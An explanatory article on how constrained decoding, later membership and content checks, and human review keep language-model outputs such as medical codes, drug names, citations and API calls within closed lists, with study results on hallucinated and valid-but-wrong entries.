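# Constrained Generation, Later Checking and Human Review for AI Outputs That Must Come from a Known List

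## Outputs that must come from a known list

A closed vocabulary is a finite list of permitted entries that some authority keeps. Drug names, billing codes, court citations and the requests a web service accepts all come from such lists, and an output that isn't on the list is useless, however sensible it looks. Hospitals, law firms and software companies now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn ordinary text into these entries. The models are good at prose, which can be worded in many ways, but a billing code must match the list character for character.

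Engineers can prevent a model from generating anything outside the list, check its output against the list afterwards, or send doubtful cases to a person. Which of these methods helps depends on the kind of error, and which errors occur depends partly on how the lists work.

### Four kinds of list and their keepers

For drugs available in the United States, the list is RxNorm. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview*, hospitals and pharmacies store the same product under many names. RxNorm gives each product one number and one standard name, which consists of its ingredient, strength and dose form. For example, "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" becomes "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", number 198013. The National Library of Medicine updates the list weekly and monthly and links it to the vocabularies of pharmacy and drug-interaction software, so a wrong number in one system can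 lead to the wrong medicine in the next. RxNorm also includes special spellings, such as FLUoxetine, to distinguish drugs whose names are commonly confused.

Medical coding uses several lists, including ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and CPT for procedures. The World Health Organization owns the parent classification of ICD-10-CM, and the CDC, the US public health agency, adapts it for American use. The American Medical Association publishes CPT. Both lists change every year. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 new diagnosis codes and 30 deletions from October 2026, and the American Medical Association's *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set* lists 299 new procedure codes and 80 deletions from January 2027. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* that a nonexistent code can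 lead an insurer to reject the claim, while a real code at the wrong level of detail changes the payment. Deleted codes get no grace period, and Physicians Practice warned doctors in *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) to expect denials from the first day.

Scholarly citations often include a DOI, a permanent identifier with a prefix that starts with "10.", a slash and a suffix. The DOI Foundation governs the system on behalf of the agencies that register DOIs. As of 2025, there were more than 391 million registered DOIs, according to Dublin Core's *International DOI Foundation*. Whoever registers a DOI chooses its suffix, so nobody can tell whether a DOI exists just by looking at it.

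Court citations have a more regular format. The Library of Congress' *United States Reports (Official opinions of the U.S. Supreme Court)* explains that in "467 U.S. 837 (1984)", 467 is the volume, "U.S." the series, 837 the first page and 1984 the year of the decision. The Supreme Court's Reporter of Decisions compiles that series. For American case law more broadly, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* searches a database of 18.1 million citations. *Legal Hallucination*, by Princeton researchers, identifies over 1,000 court filings with made-up citations. Judges increasingly impose sanctions for these citations and call the resulting burden an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

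The last case is the API, the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard format for describing an API, in which a field called "paths" holds the available addresses and operations. Whoever runs the service maintains that list. A request to an unlisted address normally fails visibly, but a request to the wrong listed address may succeed and delete a record that the user wanted to archive. Models also sometimes make up the names of software packages, which causes the same problem for programmers.

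### How a model writes a code that does not exist

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step looks anything up in RxNorm or any other list. Unless someone supplies the list, the model can rely only on probabilities shaped by the codes in its training text.

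Generating text token by token works poorly for codes. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, point out that tokenization groups a code's characters without regard to the code's structure. In ICD-10-CM, each further character narrows the diagnosis, so a model can get the broad category right and then add digits only because they often follow those first characters. For most of the models they tested, errors were most likely after the first three characters.

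*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) gives an example in which a model identified the right diagnosis but wrote its code as M54.50, where the answer key had M54.5. The model could obtain the official descriptions of the correct codes, but not the codes themselves. It still scored only 44 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of correct codes a system finds with the share of its own codes that are correct.

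The mechanism is even clearer in SNOMED CT, a large terminology for clinical records. Each identifier ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, so a merely plausible digit will usually be wrong. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of its test settings, more than 99% of the made-up codes had the wrong check digit.

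### Being on the list and being right

A lookup can determine whether a code exists, but not whether it fits the patient. An output may be right, *valid but wrong* (on the list but unsuited to the case), or a *nonexistent entry* (in the right form but not on the list).

A brain surgery study, *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, gives an example of a valid but wrong code. The language models' most common error was to add a code for cranioplasty, the repair of a defect in the skull, apparently because the report described in detail how the surgeon put the patient's own piece of bone back. The code is real and the report does mention skull bone, but the insurers' medical service could still challenge the bill.

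Born and colleagues gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases already marked, so the models only had to supply a SNOMED CT code for each phrase. The study reports the shares of right and nonexistent codes, and the middle column of the three-way split is the remainder.

| Model | Right | Valid but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
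| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

On these figures, a perfect lookup would catch between a fifth and a third of the errors, depending on the model. But the figures in the middle column are probably too high. Most of the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used a commercial coding engine to relabel the test documents. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A defensible code counts as an error if it is slightly broader or narrower than the one in the answer key.

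The nonexistent column is more reliable because it does not depend on the answer key. But "nonexistent" only means absent from one edition of one list. GPT-5.2 often answered with codes from LOINC, a different vocabulary, and some of those codes were correct for the phrase.

### GPT-5 and the meningioma reports

*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer look at the two kinds of billing error. The study tested GPT-5 on 100 reports of operations at University Hospital Leipzig on meningiomas, tumours that grow from the membranes around the brain. The model had to supply OPS codes, the German procedure codes that largely determine what a surgical department earns. A federal institute publishes the catalogue and updates it every year.

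The researchers entered each report into a fresh chat in August and September 2025 and kept the first complete answer. They compared the answers with the hospital's finalized coding and counted an answer as correct only if it covered the approach, the main procedure and all applicable extras, such as nerve monitoring during surgery. They tested all 100 reports under five conditions, which differed in the material GPT-5 received with the report.

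| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly | Total mistakes | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Rules for coding meningioma surgery | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| Sample phrases with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| All of these | 86 | 14 | 6 |

"Hallucinations" here include both nonexistent codes and real codes that GPT-5 attached to the wrong content. When the model was given the whole 662-page catalogue, it hallucinated half as often but coded no additional reports correctly. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to the catalogue being descriptive, since it lists the codes but gives little help in deciding when one applies. Rules written for this one type of operation improved the results far more.

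Averaged over the five conditions, GPT-5 produced 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused real codes per 100 reports (94 and 78 in total). The nonexistent codes were concentrated in 6.2% of reports, with about three in each. The misused codes appeared in 13% of reports, mostly one at a time and in reports that otherwise looked normal. Lehmann and colleagues note that a nonexistent code is easy to detect because it isn't in the catalogue, whereas a misused code is liable to end up in the bill.

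The study covered only one model, one operation and one hospital, and the sample phrases came from 50 other reports at the same hospital, so the 86% figure may overstate how well the method works. The paper also makes an arithmetic error in each of the first two conditions, where it lists 44 reports as correct and 66 as wrong out of 100.

### What has changed since 2023

Soroush and colleagues queried their models in December 2023, so their results are now dated. They gave the models a code's official description and asked them for the code, which is an easier task than reading a surgical report. They used more than 27,000 codes from the records of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 45.9% of codes in ICD-9-CM (the predecessor of ICD-10-CM), 33.9% in ICD-10-CM and 49.8% in CPT. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, matched less than 3% in each of the three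 code sets.

Most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes; 18.5% of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes and 6.1% of its wrong CPT codes were fabricated. GPT-4 did much better on common codes, matching 75.5% of ICD-10-CM codes in a sample weighted by how often the hospitals used each code. But Born and colleagues found almost no correlation between how rare a concept was and how often newer models made up a code for it, so rarity is a poor warning sign for nonexistent codes.

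Further training has since closed most of the gap on the description task. Hou and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, which raised its exact matches from 3% to 97%. Real clinical notes were harder, and a small Llama model got its first code exactly right 69% of the time after a second round of training on messier language. Hou and colleagues then examined 535 wrong codes from a sample of these notes and found mistakes that a model can make even when it has learned the list perfectly. In 42% of cases, nothing in the note supported the code, as with a tobacco dependence code for a patient whose note never mentioned smoking. Another note recorded a history of cervical cancer with no sign of recurrence, but the model coded it as current cancer.

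*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a similar gain for a larger Llama model, whose F1 score for exact ICD-10-CM codes rose from 0.18 to 0.70 (1 is perfect). However, the notes were synthetic and may be tidier than real ones.

The other change is to give the model a short set of candidates from the list. When Born and colleagues did this, nonexistent codes fell from between 11% and 19% of outputs to 0.003% or less. *Large language models as medical code selectors*, which tested 33 models on primary care codes, found that most produced almost no nonexistent codes when the prompt included search results. Some answers still contained a code for an expression that made no sense. Supplying the list in a usable form now largely prevents nonexistent codes, but valid codes that are wrong remain harder to avoid.

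### Three ways to hold a model to the list

*Constrained decoding* acts while the model writes. Before each token, software sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to a permitted output, and the model chooses from the rest. If the software applies the list correctly, the model cannot produce an entry that is not on it. The *blocked probability* is the share of probability that was on the removed tokens. When it is high, the model would probably have written something else without the constraint. The model may then produce a different listed item with nothing in the output to show the change, which is called a *silent substitution*. Designers can add an *abstention option*, a permitted answer that means "none of these" or "cannot tell", so that the model does not have to choose a listed item.

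Later checking does not restrict what the model generates. A *membership check* tests only whether the finished output is on the list. In Leipzig, it would have stopped the 94 nonexistent codes but passed all 78 misused ones. A *content check* tests whether a listed entry fits the case, using information other than its presence on the list. For a DOI, it could compare the title and authors on record with those in the citation.

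Human review relies on *deferral*, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of acting on the model's output. A reviewer can catch a misplaced cranioplasty code that no lookup would flag, but only by reading the surgical report. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. A busy reviewer who sees a real code beside its official description has little reason to check it against the report.

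## How constrained decoding blocks invalid entries

Constrained decoding works only if the software can identify, before each token, which tokens can still lead to a listed entry. When it can, checking the output against the same list afterward will find no invalid entries.

### From a list to a mask

The software first stores the list as a *prefix tree*, in which entries that begin with the same characters share a branch until they differ. Suppose a list contains the diagnosis codes M54.50, M54.51 and M54.59, for kinds of low back pain, and M62.830, for a muscle spasm of the back. The tree starts with a single branch, M, which splits into 5 and 6. The 5 branch continues to M54.5, then splits into 0, 1 and 9. A marker shows where each entry ends.

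When the model has to write a code, the software starts at the root of the tree and repeats five steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, just as it would without a constraint.
2. The software finds the tokens whose characters follow a branch from the current position. It permits the token that ends the output only where an entry ends.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the *mask*.
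4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, moves down the tree and goes back to the first step, until it picks the token that ends the output.

Suppose the model has written M54.5 and the probabilities for the next token are as follows.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
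| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| End of output | 0.40 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely stop at M54.5, which is not on this list. The mask prevents this by removing tokens that held half of the probability. The blocked probability is therefore 0.5, and rescaling doubles the probability of each remaining token. In general, a permitted token with original probability p gets the new probability p/Z, where Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, or 1 minus the blocked probability.

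The second step requires looking ahead, because an unfinished output that looks invalid can become valid as more is added. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues give an example in *ChopChop* (2026), which presents a tool for constraining program code. The prompt asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has so far written "1+2". The 2 is even, but more digits could still turn the text into "1+221". The tool therefore permits another digit but blocks a plus sign, which would end the number at 2. This look-ahead is easy with a finite list, since every branch of the tree leads to an entry.

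A model's vocabulary may contain "54" as well as "5" and "4", so the model can write the same code with different sequences of tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) defines a token as permissible if the text so far, with the token's characters added, can still become a valid output. This definition allows any way of splitting a valid code into tokens.

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If the software cuts the model off at a length limit, the result may be an incomplete entry. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of tests in which only 91% to 98% of the masked outputs had the required format, probably because some were cut off this way. Those outputs were worked solutions to mathematics problems. A billing code is only a few tokens long, so it should seldom hit the limit.

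### Schemas, patterns, grammars and single tokens

Developers rarely build the prefix tree themselves. They usually describe the permitted output with a schema for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and software turns the schema into masks. A schema can limit a field to a fixed set of choices, such as the four back codes above, and the mask then works as it does with the prefix tree.

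Other fields can be much looser. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) used a schema for a calendar assistant that required the tool name to be "create_calendar_event" and the date to be four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, but allowed any text for the attendee.

The date rule is a *regular expression*, a description of the form that text must have. It would accept 31 February. A pattern for DOIs can require "10.", a slash and a suffix, but the model could still make up the suffix. A regular expression prevents nonexistent entries only if it lists the valid ones. A system that uses constrained decoding can therefore produce correctly formatted codes that do not exist.

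*Grammars* are sets of rules that can nest, which suits database queries and program code, where brackets must match and one expression can contain another. But ordinary grammars have a similar weakness, because they accept any name where a name belongs. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of database queries in which all 90 outputs followed the grammar but referred to a column that did not exist.

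Zhang and colleagues restrict these positions to a closed vocabulary while the model writes. Depending on the position, the permitted names might be the columns of the database, the functions in the installed version of a library or the options that a command-line tool supports. When the model declares a new name, the software adds it to the list. In one programming example, the ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the first step of a name, while the narrower version allowed only names that the program had already declared. The researchers tested models of very different sizes, and none produced nonexistent references under this restriction. In the database test, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%.

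Zhang and colleagues also found that better models can still have the problem. When they prompted a large DeepSeek model to write code in TileLang, a specialised language for graphics processors, it used a name from a closely related language in every sample. The model had learned the related language well, so the wrong name was a likely continuation.

Some constraints apply to meaning as well as form. ChopChop can enforce properties that a standard grammar cannot express, restricting a model to programs without type errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text, or to programs equivalent to a given one. No comparable rule exists for whether a diagnosis fits a patient.

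Another approach is to give each code its own token. The model then chooses an entry in one step, and the mask only has to remove tokens that are not codes. However, the model must learn what each new token means from examples of its use, and every annual update adds more tokens. The October 2026 update of ICD-10-CM alone would require 190, some for codes with few or no examples in existing records.

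### Why masking is not the same as keeping the valid outputs

The mask guarantees a listed entry, but it also changes how likely the listed entries are relative to each other. Suppose a list contains two drugs, A and B, whose names begin with different tokens. The model gives A's first token a probability of 0.6 and B's a probability of 0.4. After A's first token, the model completes A's name with probability 0.1 and the name of an unlisted drug with probability 0.9. After B's first token, it completes B's name with probability 0.9.

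If the model ran 1,000 times without a constraint, it would on average write drug A 60 times, drug B 360 times and something unlisted 580 times. Discarding the unlisted outputs would leave 420, of which 14% would be A and 86% B. Statisticians call this *conditioning* on validity. It preserves the model's original six-to-one ratio of B to A.

Masking gives a different answer. Both first tokens can lead to a listed drug, so the mask removes neither, and the model starts A's name 60% of the time. At the second step, the mask removes the unlisted drug, leaving only A.

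| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of then completing the listed name | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the whole name | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Share after conditioning on validity | 14% | 86% |
| Share with masking | 60% | 40% |

The first step doesn't account for what the mask will remove at the second. Most of the 0.6 belonged to the unlisted drug, but the mask can't exclude that drug until its name differs from A's. By then the model has already chosen the opening they share, so A receives the whole 0.6. In the formula from Reddy and colleagues, masking divides each entry's probability by the values of Z along its path. This raises A's probability tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, but raises B's by only a ninth, from 0.36 to 0.36/0.9 = 0.4.

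Masking therefore favours listed entries that begin like an unlisted one that the model was likely to write, even if their meanings are unrelated. Suppose a hospital's list contains hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial, but not hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. If the model starts to write hydroxyzine with a token for "hydroxy", and no other name on the list starts that way, the mask forces it to write hydroxychloroquine. Diagnosis codes are somewhat safer, because codes with the same first characters belong to the same category.

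If the software always picked the most probable token, as many systems do to get consistent answers, it would choose A's opening every time and never produce B.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning can differ, using a very similar example in which an output has a 40% chance under masking and about a 6% chance under conditioning. The two methods give the same probabilities when the chance of reaching a valid ending is the same after every permitted token. They also do so when each entry is a single token, because the model then chooses the whole entry at once.

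### What exact sampling costs

The simplest way to get the conditional probabilities is to carry out the thought experiment by letting the model write freely, discarding anything unlisted and trying again. This is *rejection sampling*. With drugs A and B, 42% of attempts succeed, so an answer takes 2.4 attempts on average. In Alpay and Senturk's example, only 6.4% succeed, so it takes about 16. If a model puts a thousandth of its probability on listed entries, the average is 1,000 attempts.

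Another way is to correct each step in advance. The software multiplies the probability of each token by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to a valid ending. For the two drugs, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which rescale to 14% and 86%. But the software needs the second number in each product before the model has written anything, and finding it requires exploring every possible ending.

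For a short list, the software can have the model compute the probability of each complete entry and compare the totals. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, did this for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few answers to score. But the amount of computation grows with the list. The ICD-10 set that Hou and colleagues used for training has 74,260 codes, and scoring all of them for every line of a medical record would take a great deal of computation, even if codes with the same opening share some of it.

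Exact sampling is harder with a grammar than with a list, because a grammar can permit an unlimited number of outputs. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe it as intractable for grammars and list three families of approximation. Adaptive sampling uses earlier attempts to estimate which openings tend to fail. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a valid output, proposes changes and accepts or rejects them according to the model's probabilities. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial outputs in parallel and copies the promising ones. All three need more computation than generating a single output with masking, and they approach the right proportions only as the number of attempts or parallel outputs grows.

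Even perfect sampling can't prevent silent substitutions. In the example, the model's most probable output is the unlisted drug, at 54%. Conditioning usually replaces it with B, while masking usually replaces it with A.

### Do constraints make models reason worse?

A separate objection is that constraints make the model's answers worse in general. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 found lower accuracy when models had to answer in a fixed format, but they differ on whether the loss comes from the mask or from other changes made at the same time.

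Schall and de Melo compared free text with enforced JSON in 11 open models ranging in size from 4 to 8 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a reading test, models with further training to follow instructions did worse when restricted to JSON. Mistral 7B fell from 81.1% to 73.7% and Phi-3 from 72.8% to 63.2%. Some base models, which lack that training, improved. The scoring probably exaggerates the losses, because any answer containing the right phrase counted as correct, and longer free-text answers are more likely to contain it.

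The same study shows that results under a constraint depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers enforced JSON but kept a prompt written for free text, the base version of Mistral's score fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. Anyone who adds a constraint without changing the prompt may blame the mask for a loss that a better prompt would have avoided.

Lee and colleagues separately measured the effects of requesting a format and of enforcing it with a mask. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested the format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. The request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant change, 36 already showed it without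 the mask.

Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. The three newer ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average with enforced JSON than with free text. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. They suspect that its training covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

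Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with almost the same design. They tested six open models on 500 competition mathematics problems and found that requesting JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while also enforcing it lowered them by 10.6 to 30.6 points in total. They attribute the larger loss to the mask forcing the model to produce text to which it assigns low probability. A model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" has to begin with a curly bracket, and every later token depends on that opening.

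However, a comparison in the same paper makes the loss look very different. The fourth column below counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format, which is what a program needs.

| Model size (parameters) | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
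| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

On this measure the mask makes almost no difference. Many correct answers were useless without it because a program could not read them, but the answers produced with it were often wrong even though their format was nearly always right. This pattern doesn't hold for every task. On easier school mathematics, the largest model had 91.1% usable answers with a prompt alone and 86.4% with the mask.

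Scoring may also explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that fixed rules for extracting mathematical answers missed correct ones inside format markup, which made the loss look bigger. They had another language model judge whether answers were equivalent instead. Reddy and colleagues also used older and mostly smaller models.

Ray reports the most worrying figures, for models of up to 3 billion parameters. In the main test, a schema that left room only for the final answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, correct answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. A small model can be expected to do arithmetic badly when it has nowhere to write the intermediate step, so these results are weak evidence about masking itself.

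The calendar test is harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters filled in 200 meeting requests, and every output was valid with or without the mask. Yet the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the mask permitted everything the validity check accepted, it should have changed very little, because the model was already choosing permitted tokens. So either the mask was stricter than the check, perhaps about spacing or the order of the fields, or something else differed between the two runs. The implementation is a plausible cause, because Ray also found that one model's accuracy changed with the software that ran it.

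In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues address this problem of unequal comparisons. They tested 11 open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on arithmetic, competition mathematics and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names. They kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only whether software enforced the format. Masking generally matched or beat free generation, which is consistent with their proof that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the correct answer is permitted and the preceding reasoning is the same.

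Where the model reasoned did affect its score. In the letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it had to reason inside a JSON field under a mask. When it reasoned in ordinary text first, it scored 53.6% with no mask and 71% with a mask on only the final answer. The mask added 17.4 points by requiring the answer to have exactly four letters. In one example, the model identified the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then wrote "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter.

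Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school arithmetic with enforced JSON, mainly because a program could read only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a code block as a failure, on the grounds that the prompt did not permit one. The rule is consistent, but many real systems strip the wrapping, so it makes the unmasked models look much worse than they would be in practice.

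On balance, the evidence supports Nguyen and colleagues' main point that much of the reported harm comes from prompts, formats and a lack of room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) adds support by citing a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The mask may still do some damage of its own. In one result from Reddy and colleagues that is difficult to dismiss, a small reasoning model's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when the mask applied only to its answer, after it had finished reasoning. Accuracy was 62.6% when the model first wrote a complete draft and a second model converted it to JSON under a mask.

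Both camps give nearly the same practical advice, which is to let the model work out the answer in ordinary text and apply the constraint afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering first and then reformatting significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2. For medical coding, this would mean letting the model discuss the surgical report freely and constraining only the code at the end.

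Choosing from a list is also easier than what most of these experiments tested. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constraints that encode what is correct, as a list of real codes does. The closest test is a small one by Nguyen and colleagues, in which four models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the researchers allowed only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. Constraints reduce accuracy mainly when the model's preferred answer is not on the list and it has to find a replacement.

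None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the commercial results suggest that the loss shrinks as models improve.

### Speed

The mask takes time to compute. The simplest implementation tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, and a modern vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. A faster one computes the permitted tokens for each position in the prefix tree only when the list changes, then looks them up during generation. Where the tree has only one branch left, it can also add the remaining characters without using the model to choose them.

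Constrained decoding slows some systems more than others. Ray's calendar requests took 1.69 seconds with the mask and 1.63 without it, about 4% longer. Zhang and colleagues' system, which updates its lists of names while the model writes, produced 17.3% less text per second on average than unconstrained generation. Most of the slowdown came from the updating, since the system was 10.6% to 17.8% slower than XGrammar, a widely used program that applies fixed grammars efficiently.

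Yet Reddy and colleagues also used XGrammar and found a much greater slowdown. Their 7-billion-parameter model took about 9 seconds to answer all 500 mathematics problems without a constraint and 94 seconds with one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's time rose from 23 to 54 seconds. They processed many problems at once on a single chip, where a delay in computing the masks can hold up the whole batch. The answers may also have differed in length with and without the constraint, so the total times do not isolate the slowdown caused by the mask. Writing an unconstrained draft first added only 12 to 24 seconds to the constrained time, depending on the model.

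How a developer writes the rules can matter as much as the program that applies them. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that permit the same texts and therefore produce the same masks. One keeps the work per token constant. The other allows many ways to break the same text into parts, so the work per token can grow with the square of the text's length if the software tracks them all. A prefix tree avoids this because each entry has only one path through it. The mask is needed only while the model writes the code, so a system that reasons in free text first does this work for only a few tokens.

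## Wrong entries that constrained decoding lets through

When a mask removes nonexistent entries, their probability passes to the entries that remain, some of which are wrong. Masking can therefore raise both a model's accuracy and its rate of valid but wrong answers.

### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking cannot lower expected accuracy rests on the division by Z described earlier. If the model would write a listed entry y with probability p(y) without a mask, the mask changes that probability to

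q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the entry and each Z is the permitted share of probability at one step. No share can exceed 1, so dividing by their product cannot make the right entry less likely. If the mask removes any token that the model might have written along the way, at least one share is below 1 and the right entry becomes more likely.

The guarantee also holds for software that always picks the most probable token, because the top-ranked token still ranks first after the mask removes some of the others.

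But the formula applies to every entry on the list, right or wrong, so masking cannot make a wrong entry less likely either. In the back pain example, the model had written M54.5 and put half of its probability on permitted digits. If the right code is M54.50, the mask doubles its probability from 30% to 60%, but it also doubles the combined probability of the valid but wrong codes M54.51 and M54.59, from 20% to 40%.

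Masking can raise accuracy and the rate of wrong listed entries by different amounts. If the correct drug is B rather than A, for example, masking raises the chance of outputting B only from 36% to 40%, but raises the chance of outputting A from 6% to 60%.

The theorem holds only if the right answer is on the list. Nguyen and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy, because a typical format constraint allows any text in the answer field. Their stricter constraints were also safe, because they followed from the question. The answers in one mathematics competition always lie between 0 and 999, and the answer to the letter puzzle always has four letters. A closed vocabulary, however, may omit the right answer. If a hospital's list lacks the drug a patient takes, the mask sets the right answer's probability to zero, and every output it permits is wrong.

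### Visible failures and hidden errors

Accuracy counts only right answers, so a nonexistent code that a lookup would reject scores the same as a real but wrong code that ends up in a bill.

On a harder version of the letter puzzle, with eight names, requiring exactly eight letters raised the score of Llama 3 8B from 15.5% to 28.7%. More than 70% of its answers were still wrong, but they now had the right length. Without the constraint, anyone could have caught some of the errors by counting letters. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of constraint a "near-guaranteed, near-zero-cost gain", which is fair only if all wrong answers are equally harmful.

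Suppose a right answer does no harm and a hidden error does k times as much harm as a visible failure. If a mask lowers the rate of visible failures by V and raises the rate of hidden errors by H, it reduces total harm only when k is less than V/H. In the back pain example, V is 50 percentage points and H is 20, so the mask reduces total harm only if a hidden error is less than 2.5 times as harmful as a visible failure. A rejected code may take up a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrong drug can injure a patient.

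### What remained wrong in web API calls

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, give enough detail to estimate these quantities for a real closed vocabulary. They tested 24 open models on 395 synthetic tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. An endpoint is a web address combined with a method, such as reading or deleting. One task was to save an Asana project as a template with a given name and make it public to its team.

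The model had to complete a line of JavaScript so that it would send the right request. The researchers ran the code in an environment that recorded the request without sending it, then compared the recorded request with an answer key.

To constrain the model, the researchers wrote software that turns an OpenAPI specification into regular expressions, which narrow the model's options in stages. After the model writes a method, it can write only addresses that accept that method, then only that endpoint's parameters, then only values of the right data type. It also cannot end the call before supplying every required parameter.

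The constraint reduced invented endpoints from an average of 31% to zero and raised the average share of fully correct calls from 13% to 28%. The 28% average includes seven models that the 13% average leaves out, because they wrote no working code until the constraint forced them to use the right syntax. For the 16 models that produced working code both with and without the constraint, correct calls rose from 12% to 32%.

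What happened to the other calls can be worked out from the results for each model in the paper's appendix. The table shows averages for those 16 models. In the middle column, generation was unconstrained, and the prompt included documentation for the five endpoints that best matched the task.

| Outcome | Neither | Documentation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct call | 12% | 20% | 32% |
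| Right endpoint, wrong arguments | 26% | 51% | 13% |
| Real but wrong endpoint | 22% | 8% | 36% |
| Invented endpoint | 31% | 6% | 0% |
| Code that did not run | 8% | 15% | 19% |

The constraint eliminated invented endpoints, but the share of calls with the right endpoint rose only from 38% to 45%, while the share with a real but wrong endpoint rose from 22% to 36%. The pattern was clearest in CodeT5+ 16B, an older model that had invented 46% of its endpoints without the constraint. With it, the model's share of right endpoints rose from 25% to 26%, and its share of real but wrong ones rose from 25% to 49%.

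As a result, an endpoint's existence becomes weaker evidence that it is the right one. Of the calls to real endpoints, 63% went to the right one without the constraint and 55% with it. With documentation, the figure was 90%, because the model could read what each endpoint was for.

The documentation caused a different problem, as models added parameters they had just read about. Every Asana endpoint accepts an "opt_pretty" option, which makes responses easier for people to read, and models often included it without being asked. Combining documentation with the constraint produced the best result, 67% fully correct calls for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, though a few models did worse with both than with neither.

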